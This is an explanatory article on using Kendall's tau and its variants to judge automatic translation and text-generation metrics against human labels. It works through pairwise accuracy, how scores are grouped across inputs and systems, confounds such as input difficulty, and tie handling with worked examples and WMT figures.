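# Kendall's tau as a test of automatic evaluation metrics: agreement with human judgements and checks for spurious correlation

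## What does Kendall's tau measure, and why use it to judge a metric?

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how closely two rankings of the same things agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0. The statistician Maurice Kendall proposed it in *A new measure of rank correlation* (1938) as a coefficient that is easy to calculate and has a natural interpretation. Researchers working on AI systems that produce text use tau to decide whether they can trust an automatic metric, which is a procedure that scores the quality of a system's output, such as a translation or a summary.

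Metrics exist because human judgement is slow and expensive. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, call human evaluation the gold standard, but add that its cost and the difficulty of reproducing it limit its use at scale. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, timed professional translators rating English-to-Japanese translations. The average time per segment (a sentence or paragraph) ranged from 54 seconds, when raters saw three translations side by side, to 167 seconds in a smaller campaign whose raters saw one at a time. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, collected three expert ratings for each of ten German versions of 1,418 English segments. That is about 42,500 ratings for one language pair, which would take some 700 hours at a minute each.

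A program can score the same outputs for very little money. Some metrics, such as BLEU, long the standard in translation, count the word sequences that an output shares with a human-written reference. Others are neural networks trained on past human ratings, and a growing number are large language models prompted to give a grade. Somebody has to check the scores from any of these metrics against human scores.

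### Human labels and meta-evaluation

A human label is the quality score a person gives an output, which researchers treat as the standard. The simplest label is a rating on a numeric scale. For several years, raters at WMT, the annual machine translation conference whose competitions supply much of the evidence on this subject, scored each translation from 0 to 100. Freitag and colleagues also tried a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar).

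Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is, despite its name, a protocol for human raters, who score a translation by its errors instead of their overall impression. In the version that Freitag and colleagues set out, professional translators mark up to five errors in each segment and give each one a category and a severity. A major error counts for 5 points, a minor one for 1, and a minor punctuation error for 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25. The segment's label is the average over raters, so if three translators give it 6, 5 and 1 points, its label is 4. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the ability to tell systems apart.

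On this scale low scores are good, while most metrics give high scores to good outputs. Anyone computing tau from such data must first reverse one of the scales, or an excellent metric will come out near −1. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by counting errors as −1 and −5. MQM scores were once capped at 25 but have had no cap in the most recent years, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), which describes two Google Translate systems.

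Most WMT labels now come from Error Span Annotation (ESA), a compromise between the two kinds of label in which raters mark the errors and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. Lavie and colleagues (2025) had ESA labels for 14 language pairs and MQM labels for two. WMT (2026) switched its 2026 competition to contrastive ESA, which shows raters three outputs at once.

Researchers can use human labels to evaluate the metric itself, in what they call meta-evaluation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) describes it formally. Every system produces an output for every input, and each output receives one human label and one metric score. A meta-metric is any function that takes all these pairs and returns a single number, usually with higher meaning better. Tau is a meta-metric, and so are the older Pearson and Spearman correlation coefficients.

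A meta-metric can also measure something other than agreement. Gao and colleagues propose one that estimates how many fewer human ratings researchers need when they combine a metric's scores with a small number of labels. By this measure, even a metric whose scores run opposite to human ratings has some value. Researchers use tau for the older and more common question of whether a metric's ranking could replace the human one.

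### Counting pairs

Suppose that human raters have scored five summaries, A to E, and that a metric has scored them too.

| Summary | Human label | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.9 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 |
| C | 3 | 0.8 |
| D | 2 | 0.3 |
| E | 1 | 0.4 |

Tau compares the summaries two at a time. A pair is concordant if the metric and the humans put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. The humans rank A above B, and so does the metric (0.9 against 0.7), so that pair is concordant. The humans rank B above C, but the metric gives C the higher score, so that pair is discordant. A set of n summaries has n(n−1)/2 pairs, which here is 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. The only other discordant pair is D and E, so the remaining eight are concordant.

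With C for the number of concordant pairs and D for the number of discordant pairs, the original form of the coefficient, known as τ-a, is

τ-a = (C − D) / (n(n−1)/2).

For the summaries, this gives (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Later variants adjust the formula to handle ties, but there are none here.

A more direct way to describe the same result is to say that the metric got eight pairs out of ten right. This share, C divided by the number of pairs, is the pairwise accuracy, here 0.8. When there are no ties the two figures carry the same information. Write P for the number of pairs. Every pair is then either concordant or discordant, so D = P − C, and

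τ = (C − D) / P = (C − (P − C)) / P = 2C/P − 1 = 2 × accuracy − 1.

An accuracy of 0.8 gives a tau of 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, as before. The two measures therefore rank metrics in the same order. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, derive the identity and remark that the researchers who brought pairwise accuracy into wide use for translation never mentioned its relation to tau. The formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* looks different but also doubles the number of pairs ordered alike and subtracts the total number of pairs.

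A tau is easy to misread as a percentage, so it helps to convert it to accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order. A tau of 0.6 means 80% accuracy, a tau of 0.2 means 60%, and a tau of 0 means 50%, the average result of tossing a coin for each pair. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) prefer to report accuracy for this reason. Thompson and colleagues compared 21 metrics on the 14 systems that translated from English into German at WMT in 2022, using each system's average score. The weakest metric ordered 57 of the 91 pairs of systems as the experts did, an accuracy of 0.626 and a tau of 0.25. The strongest ordered 74, an accuracy of 0.813 and a tau of 0.63.

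### Why not Pearson or Spearman?

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely metric scores and human labels follow a straight-line relationship. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's computed on the ranks of the scores instead of the scores themselves. For the five summaries, Pearson is 0.86, Spearman is 0.8 and tau is 0.6. Because the coefficients differ even on the same data, a tau of 0.6 in one study and a Spearman of 0.8 in another are not evidence that the second metric is better.

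Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented metrics. The first rises linearly with the human scores, but with enough noise that many neighbouring outputs swap places, so Pearson is high and tau is much lower. The second puts every output in the right order, but its scores follow a curve. Tau is 1 because no pair is out of order, while Pearson is lower because the relationship isn't linear. Spearman falls between the two, close to Pearson for the noisy line and close to tau for the curve.

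The five summaries show why noise lowers tau more than it lowers Spearman's correlation. The metric has swapped two pairs of neighbours, so four of the summaries are one rank away from where the humans put them. Spearman's correlation depends on the distances between ranks, which are small here, while tau counts two of the ten pairs as wrongly ordered.

A single extreme score, by contrast, can change Pearson without changing tau. If the metric had given A a score of 90 instead of 0.9, tau and Spearman would stay the same, since A would still rank first, but Pearson would drop from 0.86 to 0.71. An extreme point can also make a metric look better. When Deutsch and colleagues added one output far above the rest on both scales to their noisy metric, Pearson rose to 0.99, while tau was 0.82. In general, tau does not change under any transformation that preserves order (Encyclopedia of Mathematics,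 *Kendall tau metric*). Squaring the metric's positive scores, taking their logarithms or moving them to another scale leaves the same pairs concordant. This is useful because the units of metrics seldom mean anything.

WMT has changed its statistic for comparing whole systems several times. Thompson and colleagues recount that its organisers used Spearman from 2007 to 2013, then moved to Pearson, partly because Spearman gives a metric no credit for a near miss between systems of similar quality. They added Kendall in 2020 and adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021, partly because a few unusually good or bad systems had been distorting Pearson. For judging individual translations, variants of tau were WMT's main statistic for over a decade, and WMT still uses statistics derived from tau for this purpose. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 competition for metrics of speech translation,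 uses tau itself.

The argument for comparing pairs is that people use metrics this way. A developer wants to know which of two systems is better, or which of several candidate translations to keep, and a metric that orders them correctly is enough for that, whatever its scale. Where the size of the scores also matters, Deutsch and colleagues advise reporting Pearson alongside tau. That seems safer in general, since a large gap between the two is informative.

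### What the use of tau takes for granted

The arithmetic of tau needs only two lists of scores. Reading the result as the quality of a metric requires more.

Judging a metric by Kendall's tau requires valid human labels, because tau measures how much two rankings disagree but not which one is wrong. The risk can be measured with data from Freitag and colleagues, in which crowd workers and professional translators judged the same ten translations of each test set, giving 45 pairs to compare. For English into German, the crowd's 0-to-6 ratings and the experts' MQM scores put 41 pairs in the same order, a tau of 0.82. For Chinese into English, they match on only 27 pairs, a tau of 0.2, and the experts ranked one human translation second, while the crowd ranked it seventh. A metric that reproduced the experts' Chinese–English order exactly would therefore get a tau of 0.2 against the crowd.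 The 0-to-6 scale probably did not cause the gap, since professionals who used it produced almost the same order as the MQM scores. But those professionals rated every segment three times and the crowd only once, so some of the gap may be noise.

Using tau also assumes that order is what matters, as it does when choosing the better of two outputs. Deciding whether an output is good enough to publish requires a threshold, and tau contains no information about where to put it. WMT's 2026 competition includes a task of this kind, detecting translations without errors, and participants have to supply the threshold themselves. A metric with a tau of 1 could still do badly there if its threshold is in the wrong place.

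Kendall's tau counts every pair equally. Reversing B and C lowers it by the same amount whether the raters found C almost as good as B or much worse. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, object that small errors can therefore change tau by flipping the order of two translations that are nearly alike. In practice, large mistakes do lower tau more than small ones, though only indirectly. A metric that swapped the scores of A and E would also misplace both of them against B, C and D, making seven discordant pairs in all, and tau would fall from a perfect 1 to −0.4.

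Equal weighting also means that two metrics can have the same tau even if only one of them ranks the best summary first. The two discordant pairs in the example lie in the middle and at the bottom of the ranking. If they were instead A and B, and D and E, tau would still be 0.6, but the metric would rank B first, and a developer who kept only the top summary would keep the wrong one.

Finally, the outputs in the test must resemble those that the metric will score in use. Tau describes one sample of outputs, and the metric may behave differently on others. For WMT 2025, Lavie and colleagues deliberately chose source texts that were hard to translate, with longer segments and a wider range of languages. On individual segments, three simple baselines that compare an output with a reference translation unexpectedly took the top places, ahead of trained metrics that had been strong in earlier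 years. The change of material is only a possible explanation, since Lavie and colleagues say that the result needs more analysis. But it is consistent with a warning from Thompson and colleagues that trained metrics are sensitive to a change of subject matter between training and use.

Even when all of this holds, a metric can agree with people for the wrong reason. A confound, or spurious correlate, is a property that correlates with the human labels in the test data but isn't the quality the labels are meant to capture. Zouhar and colleagues encountered one when they studied whether raters score a translation differently if the other translations on the screen resemble it. Correlating resemblance with scores would have misled them, because short, easy inputs lead to translations that are both alike and good. So they compared scores for the same system's output when it appeared alongside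 more similar and less similar translations, and found almost no effect. For metrics, the usual confound is length. Suppose summaries A to E have 120, 100, 90, 60 and 50 words. A program that only counts words would order all ten pairs as the humans did and get a tau of 1, compared with the metric's 0.6.

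## Should scores be compared across everything, within one input, or between systems?

The five summaries in the example above could be five systems' summaries of one article, or one system's summaries of five articles. Tau would be the same in both cases, but it would measure a different kind of agreement. In real test data, several systems process the same inputs, so researchers have to choose which pairs of outputs to count.

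Suppose N systems each produce an output for each of M inputs. In the resulting table, the cell for system i and input j holds a human label, h(i,j), and a metric score, m(i,j). N is usually between a few and a few dozen, while M can run to thousands. Researchers compute four correlations from this table. Below, τ[…] means tau computed over the outputs in the range given after the semicolon.

| Correlation | Formula | In words |
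|---|---|---|
| Pooled | τ[h(i,j), m(i,j); all i, all j] | One tau over all N × M outputs |
| Per-input | (1/M) Σⱼ τ[h(i,j), m(i,j); i = 1…N] | One tau for each input, then the average |
| Per-system | (1/N) Σᵢ τ[h(i,j), m(i,j); j = 1…M] | One tau for each system, then the average |
| System-level | τ[h̄(i), m̄(i); i = 1…N] | One tau over the systems' average scores, h̄(i) and m̄(i) |

The names vary from paper to paper, so it is safer to look for the formula. Deutsch and colleagues use "group-by-item" for the per-input correlation, whereas *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses "item level" for the per-system one. "Segment-level", the usual term in translation, can refer to any of the correlations in the first three rows.

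### What each correlation is good for

A developer who generates several translations of the same sentence and keeps the one with the highest metric score needs a metric with a high per-input tau. The metric doesn't need to compare translations of different sentences.

The system-level correlation is the relevant one for choosing which system to deploy. A metric can score single outputs poorly and still rank systems well, because random errors largely cancel when its scores are averaged over many inputs. The best metric for ranking systems therefore may not be the best for scoring single outputs. Lavie and colleagues reported that at WMT in 2025, large language models did well at ranking systems but did worse than the simple reference-based baselines on individual segments.

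The third use is flagging bad outputs, for instance to send them to a human translator. This does require comparing outputs across inputs, since the worst ones may all come from a few difficult texts. The pooled correlation suits outputs from many systems, but the per-system correlation is better for a single system already in use, because how that system compares with others doesn't affect which of its outputs need checking.

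### An example with three systems

Three systems, A, B and C, each translate an easy text and a hard one.

| Text | Scores from | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Humans | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Easy | Metric | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Hard | Humans | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Hard | Metric | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

On both texts, the metric ranks the systems in the reverse of the human order, so tau is −1 for each text and the per-input tau is −1. The systems' average human scores are 6, 5 and 4, and their average metric scores are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, so the system-level tau is also −1. Anyone who used this metric to choose a translation or a system would always choose the worst one.

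The six outputs make 15 pairs. Six pairs compare two translations of the same text, and all six are discordant. The other nine compare a translation of the easy text with one of the hard text, and all nine are concordant because both the humans and the metric score every easy translation above every hard one. The pooled tau is therefore (9 − 6) / 15 = 0.2. The per-system tau is 1 because the metric ranks each system's easy translation above its hard one, as the humans do.

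If the metric instead gave 0.85 to every translation of the easy text and 0.25 to every translation of the hard one, it could compute these scores without using the translations. Nine pairs would still be concordant, and the other six would be ties. By τ-b, a variant of tau that adjusts for ties, the pooled correlation would be 9 / √(9 × 15), or about 0.77. The per-input and system-level taus would both be undefined, because the metric would not rank the translations within a text or the systems overall.

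Both effects have names in statistics. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) defines Simpson's paradox as a relationship that changes type, for example from negative to positive, when one divides the data into groups. The first metric is an example. The second is close to Yule's association paradox, in which a relationship appears in the combined data but not within any group.

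### Why pooling rewards a sense of difficulty

Pooling scores across inputs rewards a metric for separating easy inputs from hard ones. This is appropriate when the metric is used to flag bad outputs, but not when it is used to compare translations or systems. In those comparisons, input difficulty is a confound because it affects both the human labels and the metric scores.

The size of the effect follows from counting pairs. With τ-a, the pooled value is a weighted average:

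pooled τ = w × (τ over same-input pairs) + (1 − w) × (τ over different-input pairs), where w = (N − 1) / (NM − 1).

In the example w is 2/5, so the pooled tau is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. In real data w is much smaller. For the English–German test set of WMT 2022, Deutsch and colleagues count 169 million pairs of translations, of which only about 120,000 compare two translations of the same segment. That makes w about 0.0007, so changing every same-segment pair from wrong to right would raise the pooled tau by only 0.0014. Differences between systems also affect the pooled value through the other pairs, but there they are mixed with differences between segments.

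The τ-b values below, from Deutsch and colleagues, show how the choice affects real metrics on the same test set. They cover five of the metrics that took part.

| Metric | Pooled | Per-input | Per-system |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.361 | 0.258 | 0.357 |
| Metric-X | 0.356 | 0.270 | 0.351 |
| MEE4 | 0.236 | 0.182 | 0.234 |
| MS-COMET-QE-22 | 0.226 | 0.080 | 0.228 |
| REUSE | 0.057 | −0.074 | 0.070 |

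The pooled and per-system columns are almost identical, as expected, since nearly all the pairs in both compare different segments. The per-input values are lower and can change the ranking. MEE4 and MS-COMET-QE-22 look equally good when pooled, but MEE4's per-input tau is more than twice as high. REUSE is slightly better than chance when pooled but worse than chance per input, as it is on the English–Russian data (0.078 pooled, −0.090 per-input).

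Even a good metric will have a lower tau within one input than across all inputs, because translations of the same segment are often close in quality and noise in the human labels reverses more of their pairs. A lower per-input value therefore doesn't prove that a metric relies on input difficulty. The drop from 0.226 to 0.080 for MS-COMET-QE-22 is suspicious mainly because MEE4, judged against the same labels, drops much less.

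Pooled Pearson's correlation, like pooled Kendall's tau, depends on comparisons between translations of different texts, which DiIanni and Deutsch regard as not strictly comparable. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, they prove that Pearson's correlation over a list of scores equals Pearson's correlation over the differences between all pairs of those scores. To test the effect, they treated the human scores as a perfect metric and added a random amount to each segment's scores, the same for all its translations. This preserved every difference within a segment, and of the four measures they tried, only pooled Pearson fell.

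Pooling can also raise a metric's correlation because the metric separates good systems from bad ones. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compares four metrics with a checklist score for whether a translated conversation achieved its purpose, using about 56,000 outputs from ten systems. The pooled Spearman correlations range from 0.30 to 0.53. Within each of the two strongest systems, the correlations are close to zero, and with about 5,600 scores per system, small samples are unlikely to explain this. The metrics could distinguish a weak translation program from a strong language model, but hardly the strong model's successes from its failures. The pooled figure would therefore greatly overstate how useful a metric is to someone who deployed that model.

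### When pooling lowers tau

Pooling can also have the opposite effect if the human labels are only meaningful within one input. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026), one annotator per direction ranked three systems' translations of 100 sentences between Spanish and Esperanto by picking the best and the worst. The paper reports both per-sentence and pooled taus for four metrics.

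For Esperanto into Spanish, the neural metric COMET had an average per-sentence tau of 0.42 and a pooled tau of 0.18 in absolute size. For BLEU the figures were 0.36 and 0.12. Into Esperanto, the best metric, MetricX, had 0.33 and 0.17. In all eight comparisons the pooled value was between a third and three-fifths of the per-sentence one. (The pooled values are negative for every metric except MetricX. The probable reason is that a rank of 1 means best, while a high score is good on the other metrics and bad on MetricX.)

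The labels cause this, because an annotator who ranks three translations of one sentence gives no information about whether the best of them is better than the second-best translation of another sentence, yet the pooled tau includes such comparisons. In the three-system example, suppose the humans had only ranked the systems, so that A, B and C got 3, 2 and 1 points on both texts. Suppose also that a metric ranked them perfectly on each text but scored every output on the easy text above every output on the other. The nine pairs across texts would then split into three concordant, three discordant and three tied, and the pooled τ-b would be 0.45 even though the per-input tau is 1. With ranked labels, the per-input tau is the one to report.

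### Comparing the measures themselves

Gao and colleagues systematically compared these correlations. They combined the four groupings with Pearson, Spearman and Kendall (as τ-b) to get 12 measures, and applied each to 32 metrics. Fourteen were conventional metrics such as BLEU and COMET, and 18 were GPT models prompted in different ways. The human labels came from six datasets covering translation, summarisation, story writing, dialogue and turning data into text. On the summarisation data, no two measures ranked the 32 metrics identically, and they disagreed most when their groupings differed.

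Gao and colleagues judged the measures by three criteria. The first was discriminative power, which is how well a measure tells two metrics apart. For each pair of metrics they ran a permutation test, randomly swapping the two metrics' scores 1,000 times and counting how often the difference in correlation exceeded the real one. A low average p-value across pairs means that the measure separates metrics clearly. The second criterion was consistency, which they tested by randomly splitting the inputs in half 1,000 times, each time ranking all the metrics on both halves and computing Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

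| Grouping | Average p-value, Pearson | Average p-value, Kendall | Consistency, Pearson | Consistency, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.774 | 0.753 |
| Per-input | 0.128 | 0.149 | 0.768 | 0.739 |
| System-level | 0.136 | 0.381 | 0.698 | 0.486 |
| Per-system | 0.168 | 0.192 | 0.653 | 0.618 |

Pooled Pearson was best on both counts, and Pearson beat Kendall in every grouping. System-level Kendall had the worst average p-value of all 12 measures, probably because there are so few systems to rank. Two of the six datasets have only five systems, which make ten pairs, so without ties tau can take just 11 values, and many metrics get the same value. Even with 14 systems, in the WMT 2022 English–German data, Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that 31 metrics shared only 14 distinct system-level taus, whereas Pearson gave each metric a different value.

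The third criterion was sensitivity to how finely a metric's scores are graded. A GPT model that rates texts from 1 to 5 gives only five possible scores, but averaging several of its answers gives more. Gao and colleagues expected agreement with humans to rise as the metric's scores became as fine as the human ones. Pearson and Spearman correlations did rise in the pooled, per-input and per-system groupings. Kendall correlations and all the system-level measures hardly rose, which Gao and colleagues count as a weakness. Counting this against Kendall seems debatable, because τ-b adjusts for ties and so penalises a coarse metric less in the first place.

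None of these criteria tests validity, meaning whether a measure ranks metrics by the quality that a user needs. Sorting metrics alphabetically would give each one a distinct place and the same ranking on every half of the data. Pooling can also meet these criteria and still rank metrics wrongly. Suppose a third metric scores the easy translations of systems A, B and C 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 and their hard ones 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. It ranks the systems correctly on each text and overall, but it scores hard texts above easy ones, so its pooled tau is −0.2. The metric that doesn't use the translations got 0.77. With more texts of the same two kinds, the pooled measure would rank the useless metric higher with greater confidence and more consistently from sample to sample.

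Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure depends on the scenario and the research objective. Gao, Sicilia and Shi are similarly cautious about their own measure of saved annotation. It was the most discriminating and most stable of the system-level measures they tested, but they say this does not make it a replacement for measures with other meanings.

WMT has changed its grouping as well as its coefficient. According to Deutsch and colleagues, it mostly used per-input correlations for individual translations before switching to pooling in 2021, and it reported pooled, per-input and per-system versions in 2022. Its official measure for scoring individual segments in 2026 was Pairwise Difference Pearson, according to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models. DiIanni and Deutsch designed that measure as a compromise. It computes a single Pearson correlation from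 the score differences between translations of the same input, pooled over all inputs. This keeps the large sample that makes pooled measures stable, without directly comparing translations of different texts.

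## How does tau handle ties and small differences?

The five summaries in the first example all had different human labels, so each of the ten pairs had a correct order. In real test data, raters often give two outputs the same label, so the pair has no correct order. Deutsch and colleagues found that 64,000 (53%) of the roughly 120,000 same-segment pairs in the WMT 2022 English–German data had equal labels. The share was 42% for Chinese–English and 44% for English–Russian.

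In 48,000 of the 64,000 tied English–German pairs, neither translation had any errors. Such pairs become more common as systems improve. In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's translations from English into Spanish averaged 0.12 error points per segment, or about one minor error in every eight segments.

MQM also creates ties because it adds up a few fixed penalties. Two translations with one minor error each get the same score even if the errors are very different, and five minor errors carry the same 5-point penalty as one major error, so tied translations may differ in quality. Deutsch and colleagues nevertheless trust ties between expert MQM scores much more than ties between the crowd workers' 0-to-100 ratings that WMT used before 2020.

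Metrics that imitate such ratings tie even more often. MaTESe, which marks errors and adds up their weights, gave equal scores to 72% of the English–German pairs. A version of GEMBA, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, tied 70% of them. COMET-22 and Metric-X, neural networks that output decimal numbers, tied about 1%. Gao and colleagues note that language models that grade other kinds of text also produce more ties.

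### How each variant counts a tie

With ties, every pair falls into one of five groups.

| Group | Humans | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| C (concordant) | rank the pair | ranks it the same way |
| D (discordant) | rank the pair | ranks it the opposite way |
| Tₕ | tie the pair | ranks it |
| Tₘ | rank the pair | ties it |
| Tₕₘ | tie the pair | ties it |

The original τ-a divides C − D by the number of all pairs. If humans tie 53% of the pairs, C can be at most 47% of the total, so even a metric that copied the human labels would get only 0.47. Kendall proposed τ-b in 1945 to fix this:

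τ-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₘ)).

Here C + D + Tₕ is the number of pairs that the metric ranks, and C + D + Tₘ is the number that humans rank. The formula leaves out pairs that both the metric and humans tie, so a metric that copies the human labels scores 1.

The statistician Alan Stuart proposed τ-c in 1953:

τ-c = 2(C − D) / (n²(k − 1)/k),

where n is the number of outputs and k is the number of different scores in whichever list has fewer. The denominator is twice the largest number of untied pairs that n outputs can form with only k different scores. Deutsch and colleagues print the formula without the 2 in front, which would cap τ-c at 0.5, so their τ-c values are half the usual ones.

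WMT's organisers mostly used variants of their own to grade metrics on individual translations.

| Variant | Formula | Years at WMT |
|---|---|---|
| τ₁₀ | (C − D − Tₘ) / (C + D + Tₘ) | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |
| τ₁₃ | (C − D) / (C + D) | 2013 |
| τ₁₄ | (C − D) / (C + D + Tₘ) | 2014–2016 |
| τ-b | as above | 2021–2022 |

The organisers' own variants, τ₁₀, τ₁₃ and τ₁₄, all leave out the pairs that humans tied. In 2010 the organisers did not want to penalise a metric for a small difference in its scores where humans saw none. The variants differ in how they treat a pair that humans ranked but the metric tied. In terms of accuracy, where τ = 2 × accuracy − 1, τ₁₀ counts such a tie as a wrong answer, τ₁₃ leaves the pair out, and τ₁₄ gives it half a point, the average result of guessing.

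How ties are handled matters a great deal for a metric that produces many of them. On the 2022 English–German data, MaTESe had a per-input τ₁₀ of −0.459, which looks worse than chance. When Deutsch and colleagues broke its ties at random, it rose to about 0.15. Random order contains no information about quality, so the whole gain came from replacing ties that always counted as errors with guesses that were sometimes right. COMET-22, which rarely ties, gained only about 0.005 from random tie-breaking.

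### Six translations and two metrics

Deutsch and colleagues use a small example to show that none of the older variants handles human ties well. It has six translations, and the numbers could be error points, so that 0 is a flawless translation:

- human labels: h = [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2]
- first metric: m₁ = [0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1]
- second metric: m₂ = [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5]

The six translations form 15 pairs. Humans tie the six pairs among the four flawless translations and rank the other nine. The metric m₁ also ties those six and ranks eight of the other nine correctly, but it swaps the last two translations, so it gets one pair wrong. The metric m₂ ranks all nine correctly but gives different scores to the four flawless translations, so it gets six pairs wrong.

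| Statistic | Copy of h | m₁ | m₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-a | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| τ-b | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| τ-c | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| τ₁₀, τ₁₃ and τ₁₄ | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Every statistic except τ-b has the same value for m₂ as for a perfect copy of the human labels. τ-b is lower for m₂ than for the copy, but it is almost the same for m₁ and m₂. It is (8 − 1) / √(9 × 9) = 7/9, or 0.78, for m₁ and 9 / √(15 × 9), or 0.77, for m₂. Giving different scores to six pairs that the human labels tie lowers τ-b for m₂ about as much as a single swap lowers it for m₁.

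Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) write in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that tau penalises predicted ties and never rewards them. This is slightly too strong for τ-b. A correct tie adds nothing to the numerator, but it keeps the pair out of the denominator, which is why the copy of h beats m₂. The reward is weak because a pair that humans tied but the metric ranked enters the denominator only under a square root. A metric that never ties but agrees with humans on every pair they ranked gets a τ-b equal to the square root of the share of pairs they ranked. That is √0.6 = 0.77 for m₂, and it would be about 0.69 if humans tied 53% of the pairs.

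### Inputs that drop out of the average

τ-b is undefined for any input whose outputs all get the same score from the metric, as in the three-system example, or the same label from the humans. Researchers usually leave such inputs out when they average the per-input values. Since each input has only about 15 outputs, this happens often.

Leaving out inputs where a metric gives every output the same score can raise the metric's average tau without making it better. Suppose a metric has a tau of 0.6 on five easy inputs and 0 on five hard ones, for an average of 0.3. If it gave the same score to all outputs for each hard input, those five inputs would be left out and the average would rise to 0.6, though the metric would have become less informative.

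Deutsch and colleagues divided Metric-X's range of scores into equal intervals and replaced each score with the number of its interval, so that similar scores became ties. With few intervals, many segments dropped out and the per-input τ-b of the rest rose substantially.

The problem had already distorted a comparison between real metrics. On the English–German data, MaTESe was second with a τ-b of 0.281 and Metric-X was fourth with 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered only the 773 segments it ranked, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 segments, Metric-X scored 0.296, higher than MaTESe. GEMBA with GPT-4 was first with 0.322, but part of its lead may have the same cause, since it tied almost as many pairs as MaTESe.

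Deutsch and colleagues reject counting an undefined tau as 0 because this would penalize a metric for tying outputs that humans also tied. Pearson and Spearman are also undefined for constant scores, so switching to either doesn't help.

### Accuracy with credit for correct ties

Instead, Deutsch and colleagues propose to count a pair as correct if the metric ranks it as humans do or if both tie it:

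tie-aware accuracy = (C + Tₕₘ) / (C + D + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ).

In their example, m₁ scores 14/15 (0.93) and m₂ scores 9/15 (0.60), which correspond to tau values of 0.87 and 0.20. The denominator is the number of pairs, so the score is always defined and every input counts.

The same counts show what kind of mistake a metric makes. Its precision on ties is the share of its ties that humans also tied, Tₕₘ / (Tₕₘ + Tₘ), and its recall on ties is the share of human ties that it found, Tₕₘ / (Tₕₘ + Tₕ). m₂ correctly ranks every pair that humans ranked, but its recall on ties is 0. Precision and recall on ranked pairs are defined similarly.

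On its own, this accuracy would be unfair to metrics such as COMET-22. Their decimal scores are almost never exactly equal, so they would get nearly every human tie wrong, even if they scored two flawless translations 0.912 and 0.913. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a step called tie calibration, which finds a threshold ε for each metric and treats smaller differences as ties:

1. Take the differences between the metric's scores for all pairs of outputs. Each difference is a candidate for ε.
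2. For each candidate, treat every pair whose scores differ by no more than ε as a tie, and compute the tie-aware accuracy.
3. Keep the ε with the highest accuracy, and report that accuracy.

Suppose a third metric gives the six translations 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.50 and 0.90 error points. Without calibration it has no ties, and its accuracy is 0.60, the same as m₂'s. With ε = 0.03, the four flawless translations are tied, no other pair changes, and the accuracy rises to 1. Calibration helps m₂ less because its scores are evenly spaced. Any threshold that ties neighbouring flawless translations also ties some pairs that humans ranked, so m₂'s accuracy can't exceed 10/15, or 0.67.

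The table shows how much the statistic matters for real metrics. The values are per-input results on the 2022 English–German data.

| Metric | τ-b | τ₁₀ | Calibrated accuracy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 0.322 | −0.367 | 0.573 | 4.00 |
| MaTESe | 0.281 | −0.459 | 0.582 | 0.00 |
| Metric-X | 0.270 | 0.381 | 0.605 | 0.04 |
| COMET-22 | 0.258 | 0.366 | 0.594 | 0.11 |
| REUSE | −0.074 | −0.134 | 0.534 | 0.47 |
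| Same score for every output | 0.000 | −1.000 | 0.534 | 0.00 |

A metric that gives every output the same score gets an accuracy of 0.534, because humans tied that share of the pairs. No calibrated metric can score lower, since ε can always be large enough to tie everything. An accuracy of 0.605 is therefore hard to interpret, because the minimum is 0.534 rather than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. After calibration, REUSE looks uninformative, although it tends to rank translations in the wrong order.

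If humans tie most of the pairs, a metric that ties every pair can score almost as high as the best metric. In the English–Spanish results that Freitag, Mathur and colleagues report for 2024, a metric that saw only the source text, and so gave all translations of it the same score, got 0.680. The best of the 26 metrics got 0.689. WMT gave this comparison the same weight as five others in its final average, but it made almost no difference there. Scores in the system-level comparison for the same languages ranged from 0.359 to 0.838. Freitag and colleagues acknowledge that statistics with different ranges can carry unequal weight.

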